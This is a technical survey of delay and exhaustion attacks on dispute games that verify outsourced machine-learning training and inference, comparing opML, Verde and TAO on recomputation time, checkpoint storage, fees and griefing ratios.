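# Delay and exhaustion attacks on dispute games over machine-learning computation

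## How disputes over machine-learning computation work

A dispute game is a procedure for settling which of two parties ran a long computation correctly when the referee lacks the resources to rerun it. The parties take turns narrowing their disagreement to one small step, and the referee checks only that step. Cryptographers developed the idea for ordinary programs, and blockchain developers adopted it for disputes about batches of transactions. More recently, several groups have applied it to training machine-learning models and to using them (inference). An honest party can make all its moves in a blockchain dispute within a few hours, but a single answer in a dispute about training can take hours of work on a graphics processor (GPU). A dishonest party can exploit those hours to delay a correct result or wear down whoever is defending it.

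### Delegation to untrusted providers

Developers who lack the hardware to train or run a large model rent it from a provider, usually with no guarantee that the provider does the work as agreed. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dispute protocol for machine learning, gives the example of a lazy provider that trains for less time than it claims and returns an approximate result. A malicious provider might poison the training data or plant a backdoor. The client cannot detect either problem by inspecting the file of numbers it receives.

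Cryptographic proofs offer the strongest remedy. The provider attaches a short mathematical proof that it ran the program correctly, and anyone can check the proof with little computation. But Arun and colleagues say that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network of 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, they cite over a minute to prove one forward pass and about 15 minutes to prove one training step.

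A client could instead give the same job to several providers and take a majority vote, but this works only if most of them are honest. Refereed delegation requires only one honest provider and a referee, who needs very little computing power and may be the client.

### Hashes and trace commitments

All of these games rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that yield the same string. Two parties who each hold many gigabytes of model weights can therefore check whether their weights match by comparing a few dozen bytes.

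A Merkle tree extends this to a whole sequence of states. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) gives the example of a four-step computation with intermediate results z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄. The provider hashes each result, hashes the first two hashes together to get a, hashes the other two together to get b, and hashes a and b together to get the root r. It then publishes the final result z₄ and the root r. After that, it cannot change its account of any intermediate result without changing r. A single hash that binds a party to every state of its computation is called a trace commitment.

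Suppose a challenger has run the same four steps and obtained a different root, r′. Each party reveals the two hashes beneath its root. They agree on a and differ on b, so the first two steps are not in dispute. Each party then reveals what lies beneath its b, and they differ at z₃. Both accept z₂, so the referee only needs to run the third step on z₂ to see whose z₃ is right.

### Refereed delegation and bisection

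The theory behind these disputes dates from the late 1980s and 1990s, when computer scientists studied weak referees who listen to two powerful, competing provers. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) turned it into a protocol for any efficiently computable function that uses no cryptography except a hash function. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. They also built a prototype for Windows programs, Quin, and ran it on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol for a restricted class of computations. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), a learner uses two competing provers, one of them honest, to judge the quality of models it cannot look inside.

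*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dispute protocol for the Arbitrum blockchain, describes the basic two-party game. The defender has posted a result for a computation of n steps from a starting state that both sides accept. When a challenger disputes the result, the defender posts a hash of the state after n/2 steps. The defender is now claiming that the first half of the computation leads from the starting state to this midpoint, and that the second half leads from the midpoint to the result. The challenger picks the half it disputes, the defender posts a hash of the state at the midpoint of that half, and the halving continues until one step remains. The defender must then prove that step to the referee, and wins if the proof holds and loses otherwise.

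An honest party that makes every move on time cannot lose this game. An honest defender posts only true states, so whichever step the challenger narrows the dispute to will pass the check. An honest challenger disputing a false result can always pick a half that begins with a true state and ends with a false one, and repeated halving narrows the dispute to a single wrong step, which fails the check.

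Instead of halving the disputed stretch each round, a defender can post k − 1 evenly spaced states, which shrinks it by a factor of k and cuts the number of rounds by a factor of log₂ k. Each move then takes more work, and this tradeoff matters much more when regenerating the states takes a lot of computation.

In the original scheme, a party committed only to its final state, which left a weakness when more than two parties joined. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024), which describes another blockchain dispute protocol, explains that a dishonest party could post the correct result and then lose on purpose by answering the moves wrongly. Honest parties could not rely on a stranger to defend the right answer, so each had to defend its own copy. A trace commitment removes this problem because the referee can reject any move that does not match the committed tree. Anyone can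 then defend a correct claim, so honest parties can share the work without trusting one another.

### Identical results on different GPUs

The procedure assumes that two honest parties who run the same program get the same bits, but on GPUs they often do not. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. In the common 32-bit format, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000 after rounding, and adding 100,000,000 to that gives 0. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel threads, and chips with different numbers of cores split them differently.

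Even a small difference between two values changes their hashes. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues point out that a slight numerical discrepancy between honest machines therefore produces mismatched commitments, which the protocol treats as evidence of wrongdoing. Bisection would find the first rounding difference, and one of the two honest parties would lose the dispute.

Arun and colleagues deal with this by fixing the order of operations. Their software library, RepOps, computes the independent entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry in a set sequence. The fixed order slows computation. Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer than with standard software on an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, and 374% longer on a smaller T4. The version they tested guarantees identical results only for 32-bit arithmetic and only when each party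 uses a single GPU, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs at once. Gensyn, the company behind Verde, reports in *Verde Verification System In Production* that it already uses both Verde and RepOps in Judge, its system for verifying evaluations made by models.

The other option is to agree on a tolerance and treat results within it as equal. This can work for inference, but Gensyn argues that a hashing method that tolerates small divergences would fail for training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and tiny differences grow into large ones. A tolerance also lets a dishonest party make small changes to values without detection, so the parties have to agree on its size before the game starts.

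### An example run

In a hypothetical example, a provider trains a model of 1 billion parameters for 100 hours on one GPU, in 8,000 steps of 45 seconds each. The provider uses reproducible operators, whose overhead is included in the 100 hours, so anyone with the same type of GPU and the same software can repeat the run and get the same bits.

At 4 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 4 GB. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps 8 GB of running averages, which are needed to resume training correctly. A checkpoint, the stored copy of everything needed to resume, is therefore about 12 GB. Arun and colleagues measured around 2.5 seconds to hash a state of this kind for Llama-1B on an ordinary processor. At that rate, hashing after every one of the 8,000 steps would take about 5.6 hours, and the processor can do it while the GPU trains. Storing every checkpoint would take 96 terabytes.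 The provider can easily keep a hash of every state, but it will probably keep only a small fraction of the states themselves.

Bisection finds the first disputed step among 8,000 in 13 rounds, since 2¹³ is 8,192, and a 20-way split finds it in three, since 20³ is 8,000. The referee cannot run even one training step, because that would require receiving 12 GB of data and owning a suitable GPU. Verde therefore continues the game inside the step until a single operation is left, such as one matrix multiplication. To answer at that level, the defender needs the actual state at the disputed step, and must regenerate it if it wasn't stored. A defender who kept only the starting weights would need 50 hours to get back to step 4,000.

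### Challenge windows, deadlines and bonds

The challenge window is the period after a result is posted in which anyone may object. If nobody does, the referee accepts the result. The window is typically seven days on optimistic rollups, which are blockchain systems that post results to Ethereum and treat them as correct unless someone objects. It is this long mainly because an attacker might keep honest parties' messages out of the Ethereum blockchain for a while, not because of computing time. Arbitrum's documentation describes seven days as the longest an attacker could do this before the community stepped in. Berger, Felten and colleagues give the same rationale in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*.

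In the example run, a challenger who starts repeating the training when the provider posts the result needs 100 of that week's 168 hours to find out whether there is anything to dispute. With a GPU half as fast, the challenger needs 200 hours and misses the deadline. Verde avoids this by having two providers run the job from the start, so that they can compare results as soon as both finish, but the client then pays for the training twice.

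Once a dispute begins, each move has a deadline, and a party that misses it loses. Deadlines are necessary because a party about to lose could otherwise stop answering. But the referee cannot determine why an answer is late. The party may be stalling, an attacker may be blocking its messages, or its GPU may still be running the disputed part of the computation.

To make bad behaviour costly, each party deposits a bond before taking part, and the loser forfeits it. Some of the forfeited money can go towards the winner's expenses, but only after the verdict. Until then, an honest party has to cover its own costs and leave its bond locked up.

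### What one honest participant needs

Designers of these systems commonly claim that one honest participant is enough. This is correct in the narrow sense that a single honest party who answers every move will establish the right result, however many liars take part. But Arun and colleagues note that if every provider is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining provider's wrong output.

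The claim assumes that the honest party can answer every move. Nehab and colleagues list three resources that an honest party can run out of during a dispute: money for transaction fees to submit moves, computing capacity to work out correct answers, and money for bonds. Alvarez and colleagues list the same three. A party that runs out of any of them drops out and loses, even though it was right. In *Fraud proofs war*, a conference talk comparing three blockchain protocols, Donno (2024) likewise concluded that attackers who try to outlast defenders economically make the single-challenger assumption much more complicated than its originators envisaged.

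Nehab and colleagues therefore count resources instead of people. They define "one honest player" as a unit of resources spent on defending the correct result, and a protocol's security depends on how many such units it takes to defeat an attacker with a given budget. This seems the right way to read any claim that a protocol needs only one honest party, because a hobbyist with one GPU and a cloud company each count as one, but the company could survive attacks that would defeat the hobbyist.

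In training disputes, a defender can also run out of time, even if it has money left. Each training step needs the output of the one before, so a defender in the example run cannot regenerate a 5-hour stretch in half an hour by hiring ten GPUs. RepOps also does not guarantee identical results across several GPUs. The defender can use extra GPUs to work on separate stretches, provided that it stored a checkpoint at the start of each, and it can look for a faster GPU. If neither saves enough time, it misses the deadline.

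### Delay attacks and exhaustion attacks

In a delay attack, the attacker tries to postpone acceptance of a correct result. Ed Felten, a co-founder of Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, explains in the company's *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* that such an attacker does not try to get a false result accepted, and does not shut the system down as a denial-of-service attack would. Moves continue and the referee works normally, but no result becomes final. The attacker forfeits at least one bond as the price of the delay. Felten gives the example of the 2018 Arbitrum design, in which a participant could post a false result, lose its bond, and repeat this for as long as it was willing to pay. Nehab and colleagues suggest extortion, or a rival's wish to damage a system's reputation, as motives.

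In an exhaustion attack, the attacker tries to change the verdict by forcing so much work or expense on the defender that the defender misses a deadline. The referee then rejects a correct result or accepts a false one. If the dispute decides who owns a large sum, a successful attack can earn many times what it cost, which delay alone rarely does.

Alvarez and colleagues observe that a delay attack can become an exhaustion attack, because an attacker who keeps a dispute going for a very large number of moves also drains the party that has to answer them. Their remedy for exhaustion is a protocol that makes the attacker commit far more resources than the honest side and lets honest parties pool theirs. They want to limit delay by making each additional stretch extremely expensive for the attacker.

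The order in which the referee hears disputes affects which attack is easier. An attacker can pose as many challengers at once by using false identities, called Sybils. Canetti and colleagues proposed two ways of handling several opponents, and Nehab and colleagues show that Sybils can exploit both. If the referee eliminates one dishonest party per round, each additional Sybil prolongs the dispute. If all the disputes run simultaneously, each additional Sybil gives the honest party more work to do at the same time. A referee can limit who may take part, but the limit may also exclude the one honest party on whom the result depends.

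## What a defender must recompute to answer a move

Most moves in a dispute consist of sending hashes, and hashing a state takes seconds once the defender has it. Recomputing a state takes much longer, and the GPU time needed depends on what the defender stored and on which states the rules of the game require it to produce. opML, Verde and TAO, three published dispute games for machine learning, require different states.

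### opML

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a game for disputes about inference, refereed by a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain. Ethereum charges a fee for every operation a contract performs, measured in units called gas. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of integers would take over 3 billion gas, far more than Ethereum allows in one block. Neural networks consist largely of such multiplications, so the game has to continue until the disagreement is over a computation much smaller than one matrix multiplication.

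In the basic two-party game, the defender posts the midpoint state and the challenger picks a half. In opML, the challenger instead claims a midpoint state, and the defender replies only that it agrees or disagrees. The dispute moves to the second half if the defender agrees and to the first if it disagrees. The reply is a single bit, but the defender still needs its own hash of the midpoint to know which reply is right. If it guessed and disagreed with a correct midpoint, the challenger could win at the last step by proving that state correct.

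In the simplest version of opML, both parties run the whole inference inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose instructions the contract can also execute. It can address at most 4 GB of memory, but the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Conway and colleagues use as their example takes up about 26 GB. The virtual machine also can't use a GPU, which they estimate would make the computation tens or hundreds of times faster.

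They therefore split the game into two phases. Developers represent a neural network as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as matrix multiplications. In phase 1, the parties bisect over the nodes and compute the states on their ordinary hardware, including GPUs. In phase 2, they translate the one disputed node into instructions for the virtual machine and bisect again until one instruction is left, which the contract executes. The virtual machine fetches data only as needed, so the model no longer has to fit into 4 GB. The contract checks a short cryptographic proof that phase 2 starts from the state the parties agreed on in phase 1.

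If a network has n equal nodes, the GPU takes one unit of time per node, and the virtual machine is α times slower, then running everything in the virtual machine takes nα units, while the two-phase version takes n + α. With 1,000 nodes and α = 100, that is 100,000 units against 1,100, a speedup of about 91 times. Conway and colleagues give the speedup as α, which is a good approximation when there are many nodes of similar size.

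Real networks have some nodes that are much larger than others. If one matrix multiplication accounts for 5% of the work, running it in a virtual machine 100 times slower than the GPU takes five times as long as the whole inference on the GPU. A dishonest challenger can steer the dispute to this node by stating true midpoints before it and false ones after it. The large node also needs the most rounds. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix multiplication involves a billion separate multiplications, so phase 2 takes at least 30 rounds, compared with 10 rounds to find the node among 1,000. Conway and colleagues suggest shortening phase 2 by stating several intermediate states per round and by using a proof system that covers many instructions at once.

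opML's developers have published few measurements. *OPML*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports a test with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Inference took under 2 seconds in the virtual machine, and the whole challenge took under 2 minutes on a local test blockchain. Exchanging moves therefore probably took much longer than computing them, but the test used the single-phase version and a tiny model, so we can infer little from it about disputes over a large one. opML could in principle handle training too, by bisecting first over the training steps and then over the graph of the disputed step. A project roadmap reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists training and fine-tuning as pending and GPU acceleration as work in progress.

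### Verde

Verde first finds the training step where two providers' results diverge. Both providers run the same job and save checkpoints at fixed intervals. If their final hashes differ, each sends the referee the hashes of all its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that don't match. Both providers then rerun the stretch just before that point, save checkpoints at shorter intervals, and send those hashes. They repeat this until the stretch is a single step. Arun and colleagues chose this method over halving because the lists contain fewer than 100 hashes, and sending a whole list at once is quicker than searching it over several rounds.

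The second phase narrows the dispute to a single operation within the disputed training step. A training step runs the model forwards on some data, works backwards to compute how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights and the optimizer state. Each provider reruns the step, makes a record of each operation containing the hashes of its input and output tensors (arrays of numbers), and sends the referee a hash of each record. The referee then looks for the first record on which the providers differ.

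Verde prevents a dishonest provider from defending one version of the step in the first phase and another in the second. Each checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the records of the step that produced the checkpoint, so the referee can rebuild the root from the list it receives in the second phase and compare it with the root from the first phase.

Often the referee can settle the dispute without any machine-learning computation. If the two records describe different operations, it checks them against the model the client specified. If they list different inputs, it traces the input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation whose output both providers accept. It has to run the operation itself only if the inputs match and the outputs differ. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. That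 is still too much for an Ethereum contract, which has no built-in support for floating-point numbers. They leave a version for contracts to future work.

The defender can answer the first phase with hashes alone, but in the second it may have to send the referee the actual inputs of the disputed operation.

### TAO

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that honest parties obtain identical bits. They ran 50 sample inputs for each model on several types of GPU and measured how much each operation's outputs differed between machines. They set each operation's tolerance at three times the largest differences observed. With these tolerances, honest runs on 1,000 inputs never led to a dispute.

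If a challenger reruns an inference and gets a result outside the tolerance, the defender divides the graph into N consecutive slices. For each slice, it posts hashes of the inputs and outputs, with proof that the slice belongs to the agreed model. The challenger reruns the slices in order and names the first one whose output is outside the tolerance, which commits it to accepting all the earlier ones. The defender divides the named slice in the same way, and the two repeat the process until one operation remains. The defender may then have to prove that its output for that operation lies within the worst-case rounding error. For language models, this limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured tolerance, so the challenger can instead ask a small committee to rerun the operation and vote.

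The tolerance increases the amount of data the parties must exchange, because hashes can't show how close two sets of numbers are. The challenger also needs the defender's actual numbers at the edges of each slice, which in inference are the intermediate results for one input. Yao and colleagues say that TAO could be extended to training by first bisecting over the states after each training step, but all their experiments concern inference. In the example run, each training state is 12 GB, and the challenger would need a copy of every one it wanted to compare.

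### The cost without stored states

A defender in the example run that kept only the starting weights needs 50 hours to reach the first midpoint. If it saves that state, the next midpoint is 25 hours away whichever half the challenger picks, and the one after that 12.5 hours. The total is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … ≈ 1

so the defender repeats about one full run, or 100 hours of GPU time. This only holds if it saves the midpoints as it goes. A defender that always went back to the starting weights would need about 12 full runs for a dispute near the end of training, because each of the 13 moves would involve repeating most of the run.

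Dividing the stretch into more parts does not change the total the defender must recompute. To post the states between N equal parts, the defender must run (N − 1)/N of the stretch. In the next round it runs (N − 1)/N² of the original computation, then (N − 1)/N³, and these fractions also add up to 1. With a 20-way split, the dispute takes three rounds instead of 13, but the first move takes 95 hours instead of 50. Larger splits reduce messages and fees, but the defender can reduce its GPU time only by storing states.

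The measurements for TAO fit this calculation well. Yao and colleagues ran disputes on four models with N = 2 and counted the arithmetic operations the challenger performed before the dispute narrowed to a single operation of the network. They reported the count as a multiple of one forward pass (one run of the model on an input).

| Model | Rounds | Challenger's work, in forward passes | Gas for the whole dispute |
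|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 11 | 0.50–1.06 | 1.98 million |
| ResNet-152 | 11 | 0.51–1.05 | 1.98 million |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 12 | 0.39–1.24 | 2.07 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.46–1.00 | 2.16 million |

The figures vary around 1 because some operations take far more work than others. If the first half of the operations accounts for 70% of the work, rerunning it takes 0.7 of a forward pass instead of 0.5. The figures exclude the defender's work and the forward pass the challenger needed to discover the discrepancy. That pass brings the challenger's total to between 1.4 and 2.2 passes.

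For BERT-large, Yao and colleagues also tried splitting the graph into more parts (N) per round. The number of rounds fell from about 11 at N = 2 to about 3 at N = 12 and above. The time per dispute dropped steeply until N was about 6 and then levelled off, because most of the remaining time went into the first round, which covers the largest part of the graph. They recommend 8 to 12 parts.

### Checkpoints and storage

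A provider that saves N checkpoints during training can answer the first round of a Verde dispute from its records. It then reruns one of the N stretches to produce finer checkpoints, then one part of that stretch, and so on. As a share of the original training, the work is

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

This comes to 5.3% for N = 20 and 1.01% for N = 100, consistent with the limits of 6% and 1.1% that Arun and colleagues give.

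Twenty checkpoints divide the example run into stretches of 400 steps. The defender takes 5 hours to rerun the disputed stretch, saving a state every 20 steps. It then reruns 20 steps in 15 minutes to get the hash after each step, and finally reruns the disputed step in 45 seconds to record its operations. The total is 5.26 GPU-hours, 5 of them for one move. Extra checkpoints are therefore most useful if the provider saves them during the original training, because that shortens the longest move.

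| States kept from training | Storage before the dispute | Longest move | Total recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only, with halving | 4 GB | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| 20 checkpoints | 240 GB | 5 hours | 5.26 hours |
| 100 checkpoints | 1.2 TB | 1 hour | 1.01 hours |
| All 8,000 states | 96 TB | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |

The defender also needs free space during the dispute. With 20 checkpoints per level, rerunning the first stretch produces another 240 GB, which the defender can overwrite in the next round. It has good reason to keep the original 20 checkpoints, because someone else may dispute a different part of the run.

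Published storage figures can understate how much space checkpoints need. For Llama-8B, Arun and colleagues give a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100, but they count only the weights. A full checkpoint also includes Adam's running averages, which make it three times as large. With 8 billion parameters and 4 bytes per value, 20 full checkpoints take up 1.9 TB instead of 640 GB, and 100 take up 9.6 TB instead of 3.2 TB.

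Fine-tuning can need much less storage, because it often changes only a small part of the model. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a proposal for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, each checkpoint is about 39 MB, so saving the initial state and all 200 subsequent states of a run would take less than 8 GB. Time was a tighter limit than disk space. Saving a checkpoint every five steps added about 1% to the run time for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.5% for a 14-billion-parameter one, but saving one every step or every two steps pushed the overhead above the design's 2% limit.

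A checkpoint is useless in a dispute if the defender can't reproduce the computation that followed it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes an auditing system for fine-tuning that lets providers save fewer checkpoints and recompute the missing ones, but the recomputed states must match the original hashes bit for bit. This requires deterministic software and a consistent hardware and software setup. A provider that upgrades its software between training and the dispute may no longer be able to defend a correct result. Reproducible operators such as RepOps would give it more freedom to change hardware, but training would be slower.

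There is some evidence that a resumed run can match the original exactly. *ZOCheck* (2026) presents a system for recovering from crashes during fine-tuning and tests it on runs interrupted once or three times. After every step, hashes of all the parameters matched those of an uninterrupted run. The runs used a training method that estimates gradients from forward passes alone, so the result may not hold for ordinary training with Adam.

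### Hashing every step

A provider can avoid most of the reruns in the first phase by hashing the state after every training step during the original run. The 8,000 hashes in the example take up 256 KB at 32 bytes each. During a dispute, the provider looks up the hashes the referee requests, so the parties can locate the disputed step without using a GPU. The root of a Merkle tree over the 8,000 hashes also serves as the trace commitment.

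In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the provider hashes the weights at a chosen interval and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. An auditor who suspects a problem repeats the whole training run, builds its own tree, and compares the two from the root down. Neither side has to train between rounds of the comparison. The tree takes up only kilobytes, whereas storing GPT-2's weights would take 2.78 GB per step.

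Srivastava and colleagues' method of making different GPUs agree adds to the storage, however. The provider records which way it rounded certain intermediate results, and the auditor copies those decisions. For GPT-2, this record takes up about 20 MB per training step after compression, or 160 GB for a run of 8,000 steps. Their game narrows the dispute only to the interval in which the two runs diverged, and a judge has to rerun that interval. They assume the judge can rerun about one training epoch, a full pass through the data. An Ethereum contract can't do nearly that much computation, which is why Verde needs its second phase.

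Arun and colleagues considered having providers send a hash of every step but rejected this as too slow for large models. Hashing the weights and Adam state took them 2.5 seconds for Llama-1B and around 15 seconds for Llama-8B. Whether this is too slow depends on how long a training step takes. In the example run, where steps take 45 seconds, a single processor easily keeps up and spends about 5.6 hours hashing in total. If steps took one second, a single processor would fall further behind with every step, and the provider would have to add processors or hash less often.

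The 5.6 hours is also a lower bound for Verde, because the 2.5 seconds per step covers only the weights and the optimizer state, while a Verde checkpoint hash is built from the inputs and outputs of every operation in the step. The gradients, which the optimizer uses to update each weight, would add another 4 GB. At the same speed, each step would take about 3.3 seconds and the run 7.4 hours. The intermediate results of the forward and backward passes would add more time, and their size grows with the amount of data in each step.

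A provider could probably avoid most of this extra hashing by committing to the weights and optimizer state after each step and hashing individual operations only for the disputed step. The referee would then have to check that those operations start from the state committed before the step and produce the state committed after it. This would require changing Verde's format, which uses a single hash for both the operations and the checkpoint.

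A defender with a complete list of hashes still needs the numbers for the disputed step, and must recompute them from the nearest earlier checkpoint. With 20 checkpoints, that can be up to 400 steps back. Regenerating a randomly placed step takes about 2.5 hours on average, half as long as without the hashes. But a dishonest challenger can choose the last step before a checkpoint, which takes the full 5 hours, so hashing every step reduces the worst case only from 5.26 hours to 5. The hashes make the early rounds very quick but leave the defender with one long move when the parties turn to individual operations.

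Dense hashing therefore lets the defender answer the early rounds immediately, and frequent checkpoints shorten the last stage. With 100 checkpoints and a full list of hashes, the defender in the example needs at most an hour of GPU time per dispute.

### Inference and training compared

A dispute about training can require recomputing a much smaller fraction of the original job than a dispute about inference, but the recomputation takes longer. A defender in Verde with 20 checkpoints repeats about 5% of the training run, while TAO's challenger repeats between 0.39 and 1.24 of a forward pass. In the example run, that 5% takes more than five hours, whereas Conway and colleagues cite about one second for a GPT-3.5 inference on an A100.

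In disputes about inference on Ethereum, the fees are far larger than the GPU costs. TAO's disputes used about 2 million gas each on a test network. Each dispute would cost 0.002 ether at a gas price of 1 gwei (a billionth of an ether) per unit, or 0.02 ether at 10 gwei. Conway and colleagues cite a raw computing cost of $0.001 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-3.5, though this figure is more than two years old. At 1.24 times that rate, recomputing 1,000 tokens costs the challenger about an eighth of a cent. The fees at 1 gwei exceed this as long as an ether is worth more than 62 cents. With ether at $2,000, they would be $4, over 3,000 times the GPU cost.

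Larger splits would reduce the fees somewhat. In TAO's measurements, each extra round added about 89,000 gas, which implies that about half of the 2 million gas doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Going from 11 rounds to 3 might therefore save around a third, although the defender would have to post more hashes in each round. Yao and colleagues point out that the protocol doesn't need a blockchain. A coordinator both parties trust could run it without charging gas, and the dispute would then cost little more than the GPU time.

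In training, the GPU cost of recomputation grows with the length of the run, while the fees grow only with the number of rounds. If a dispute over the example run also used 2 million gas, the fees would be the same $4 under the assumptions above. At a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour, the defender would spend about $10.50 on recomputation with 20 checkpoints, or $200 with only the starting weights. A defender who has just paid for 100 hours of training could probably afford either amount.

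The resource that runs out first therefore depends on the job. For a single inference on Ethereum, it is money for transaction fees, because the parties can recompute everything in seconds for a fraction of a cent. The same is probably true of small fine-tuning jobs where the provider can store nearly every state. In a dispute over a long training run, it is time, because the defender can pay for 5 hours of GPU work but can't finish it in one. Before anyone challenges the result, the defender has to decide how many checkpoints to store. For a model the size of the example, 1.2 TB of disk space is a modest amount to set aside to cut the longest move to an hour. The choice is harder for larger models. A 70-billion-parameter model trained in the same way would produce checkpoints of 840 GB, and keeping 100 of them would take 84 TB.

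## What a false challenge costs each side

A false challenge to the example run forces a defender with 20 checkpoints to spend 5.26 GPU-hours on answers. The challenger can make up its own hashes on a laptop. How attractive this is to someone who only wants to cause harm depends on the griefing ratio, which is the loss an attack inflicts on its victim divided by what it costs the attacker. In disputes about machine learning, the defender's loss has to include GPU time:

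griefing ratio = (defender's GPU time + fees + cost of locked capital) / (attacker's forfeited bond + fees)

The cost ratio of a false challenge is the defender's costs, minus any compensation it receives, divided by the attacker's costs, including any computing it does. If the ratio is above 1, the defender loses more money than the attacker spends.

### The ratio for the example run

A bond earns nothing while the referee holds it, so locking up capital has a cost. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* treats lost yield on the 3,600 ETH bond behind each posted result as an expense, which the foundation offsets by paying service fees. At a hypothetical yield of 3% a year, locking up that bond for a week costs about 2 ETH.

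In the example run, suppose that the two sides split the $4 in fees evenly and that the defender locks up a $1,000 bond for a week at 5% a year, which costs it about $1. With 20 checkpoints and GPU time at $2 per hour, the defender loses about $13.50 in fees, GPU time and locked capital. If the challenger has no bond to forfeit, it loses only its $2 in fees, so the defender loses nearly 7 times as much. If we counted only fees, their losses would be equal.

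| Job and stored states | Defender's loss | Ratio with a $10 challenger bond | Ratio with a $100 challenger bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example run, 100 checkpoints | $5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Example run, 20 checkpoints | $13.50 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| Example run, starting weights only | $203 | 17 | 2 |
| $100 million run, 20 checkpoints | $5.3 million | 440,000 | 52,000 |

A bond that works well for a small job is therefore useless for a large one. Fees don't compensate for this, because they barely depend on the size of the job. Berger and colleagues estimate that an honest party in an Arbitrum dispute has to post at most about 60 transactions of roughly 0.5 million gas each. At 1 gwei and $2,000 per ether, those transactions cost $60, which is more than the GPU time in the example run but negligible for a $100 million run.

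*Fraud Proof Protocols*, a comparison on Arbitrum's research forum, inverts the ratio, dividing the attacker's budget by the defender's cost, so a higher number is better for the defender. With an attacker budget of 3 million ETH and a cost of 1.3 ETH to contest each challenge, the ratio is about 750. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per challenge. If contesting a challenge also took $5.3 million of GPU time, or about 2,600 ETH, the same formula would give only 17.

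### What an attacker can do without computing

An attacker that hasn't run the job doesn't know the true intermediate hashes. If it makes up a list of 20 checkpoint hashes, the first one is wrong, so the dispute narrows to the first stretch. If it makes up the hashes in the next round too, the dispute ends at step 1.

This ignorance does not weaken the attack against a defender that stored 20 checkpoints and no other hashes. All the stretches between checkpoints are the same length, so rerunning any of them, including the first, takes five hours. A defender that hashed every step during training can look up its answers until the dispute reaches step 1, then rerun that step from the starting weights in 45 seconds, at a cost of 2.5 cents. If the attacker could steer the dispute to step 400, the last before a checkpoint, the same defender would have to work for five hours, 400 times as long.

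To steer the dispute to the 400th step, the attacker needs the true hashes of the first 399, which take almost five hours to compute on the same type of GPU. The attacker therefore spends about as much on computing as the defender does. Targeting a later step doesn't help, because reaching it takes the attacker longer while the defender never has to go back more than 400 steps. This makes hashing every step a good defence against attackers that have to do their own computing.

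This protection fails if the defender publishes its hashes first, because the attacker can copy the first 399 and make up the rest. In some games the attacker doesn't even have to copy. In TAO, for example, the challenger only has to name a slice, so it can choose any operation in the network without running the model.

In TAO, a false challenge may require much more computation from the defender than the published measurements suggest. The 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes that Yao and colleagues measured do not include the proof that the challenger can demand from the defender once a single operation is left. If producing that proof takes 10,000 times as much computation as the operation itself, which Arun and colleagues give as a minimum for proofs in general, then proving an operation that accounts for 1% of the model's computation takes as much computation as 100 forward passes.

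opML offers less to copy, because the challenger states the midpoints itself. An attacker that makes them up ends up at the first node. To steer the dispute to a large matrix multiplication, which the defender then has to rerun in the slow virtual machine, it needs the true midpoints, but it can find them by running the inference on a GPU for a few seconds.

### Simultaneous and sealed submission

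To prevent copying, a protocol can make both sides commit before either sees the other's hashes. A trace commitment already provides most of this protection, because the root reveals none of the hashes beneath it. If the challenger must also publish its own root before the defender reveals anything more, an attacker can still fill a tree with 8,000 made-up hashes in a moment, but it can't insert true ones later. In Verde, the providers can get the same protection by sending their lists privately to the client, if the client acts as referee and waits for both.

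Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, proposes sealed submission for a related problem on rollups, where participants wait for someone else's challenge and copy it. Each participant first posts a single hash of its decision, the block number and a random number, then reveals all three values after a deadline. The contract checks that they match the hash. Lee points out that both phases require extra transactions, and that posting a sealed decision may give away that a challenge is coming. Participants could hide this by submitting sealed decisions regularly, whether or not they want to challenge. For a training dispute, the added fees would be trivial compared with the cost of the GPU time at stake.

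Sealing works only while the hashes are secret. A dispute reveals many of them, so a second attacker can copy what the defender showed the first, unless the referee collects every challenger's root before the first dispute begins. Sealing also doesn't protect against a malicious provider that did the work. One of Verde's two providers could train the model correctly, keep all the true hashes, and submit a tree that departs from them at whichever step burdens the other provider most.

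### TAO's incentives

Yao and colleagues analyse whether false challenges pay. When the defender's result is correct, they give the challenger's expected payoff as

−C_ch − (1 − ε₂)D_ch

where C_ch is the cost of rerunning the task and checking the disputed operation, D_ch is the challenger's deposit, and ε₂ is the probability that the procedure wrongly finds against an honest defender. They want this payoff to be zero or less in order to deter spam.

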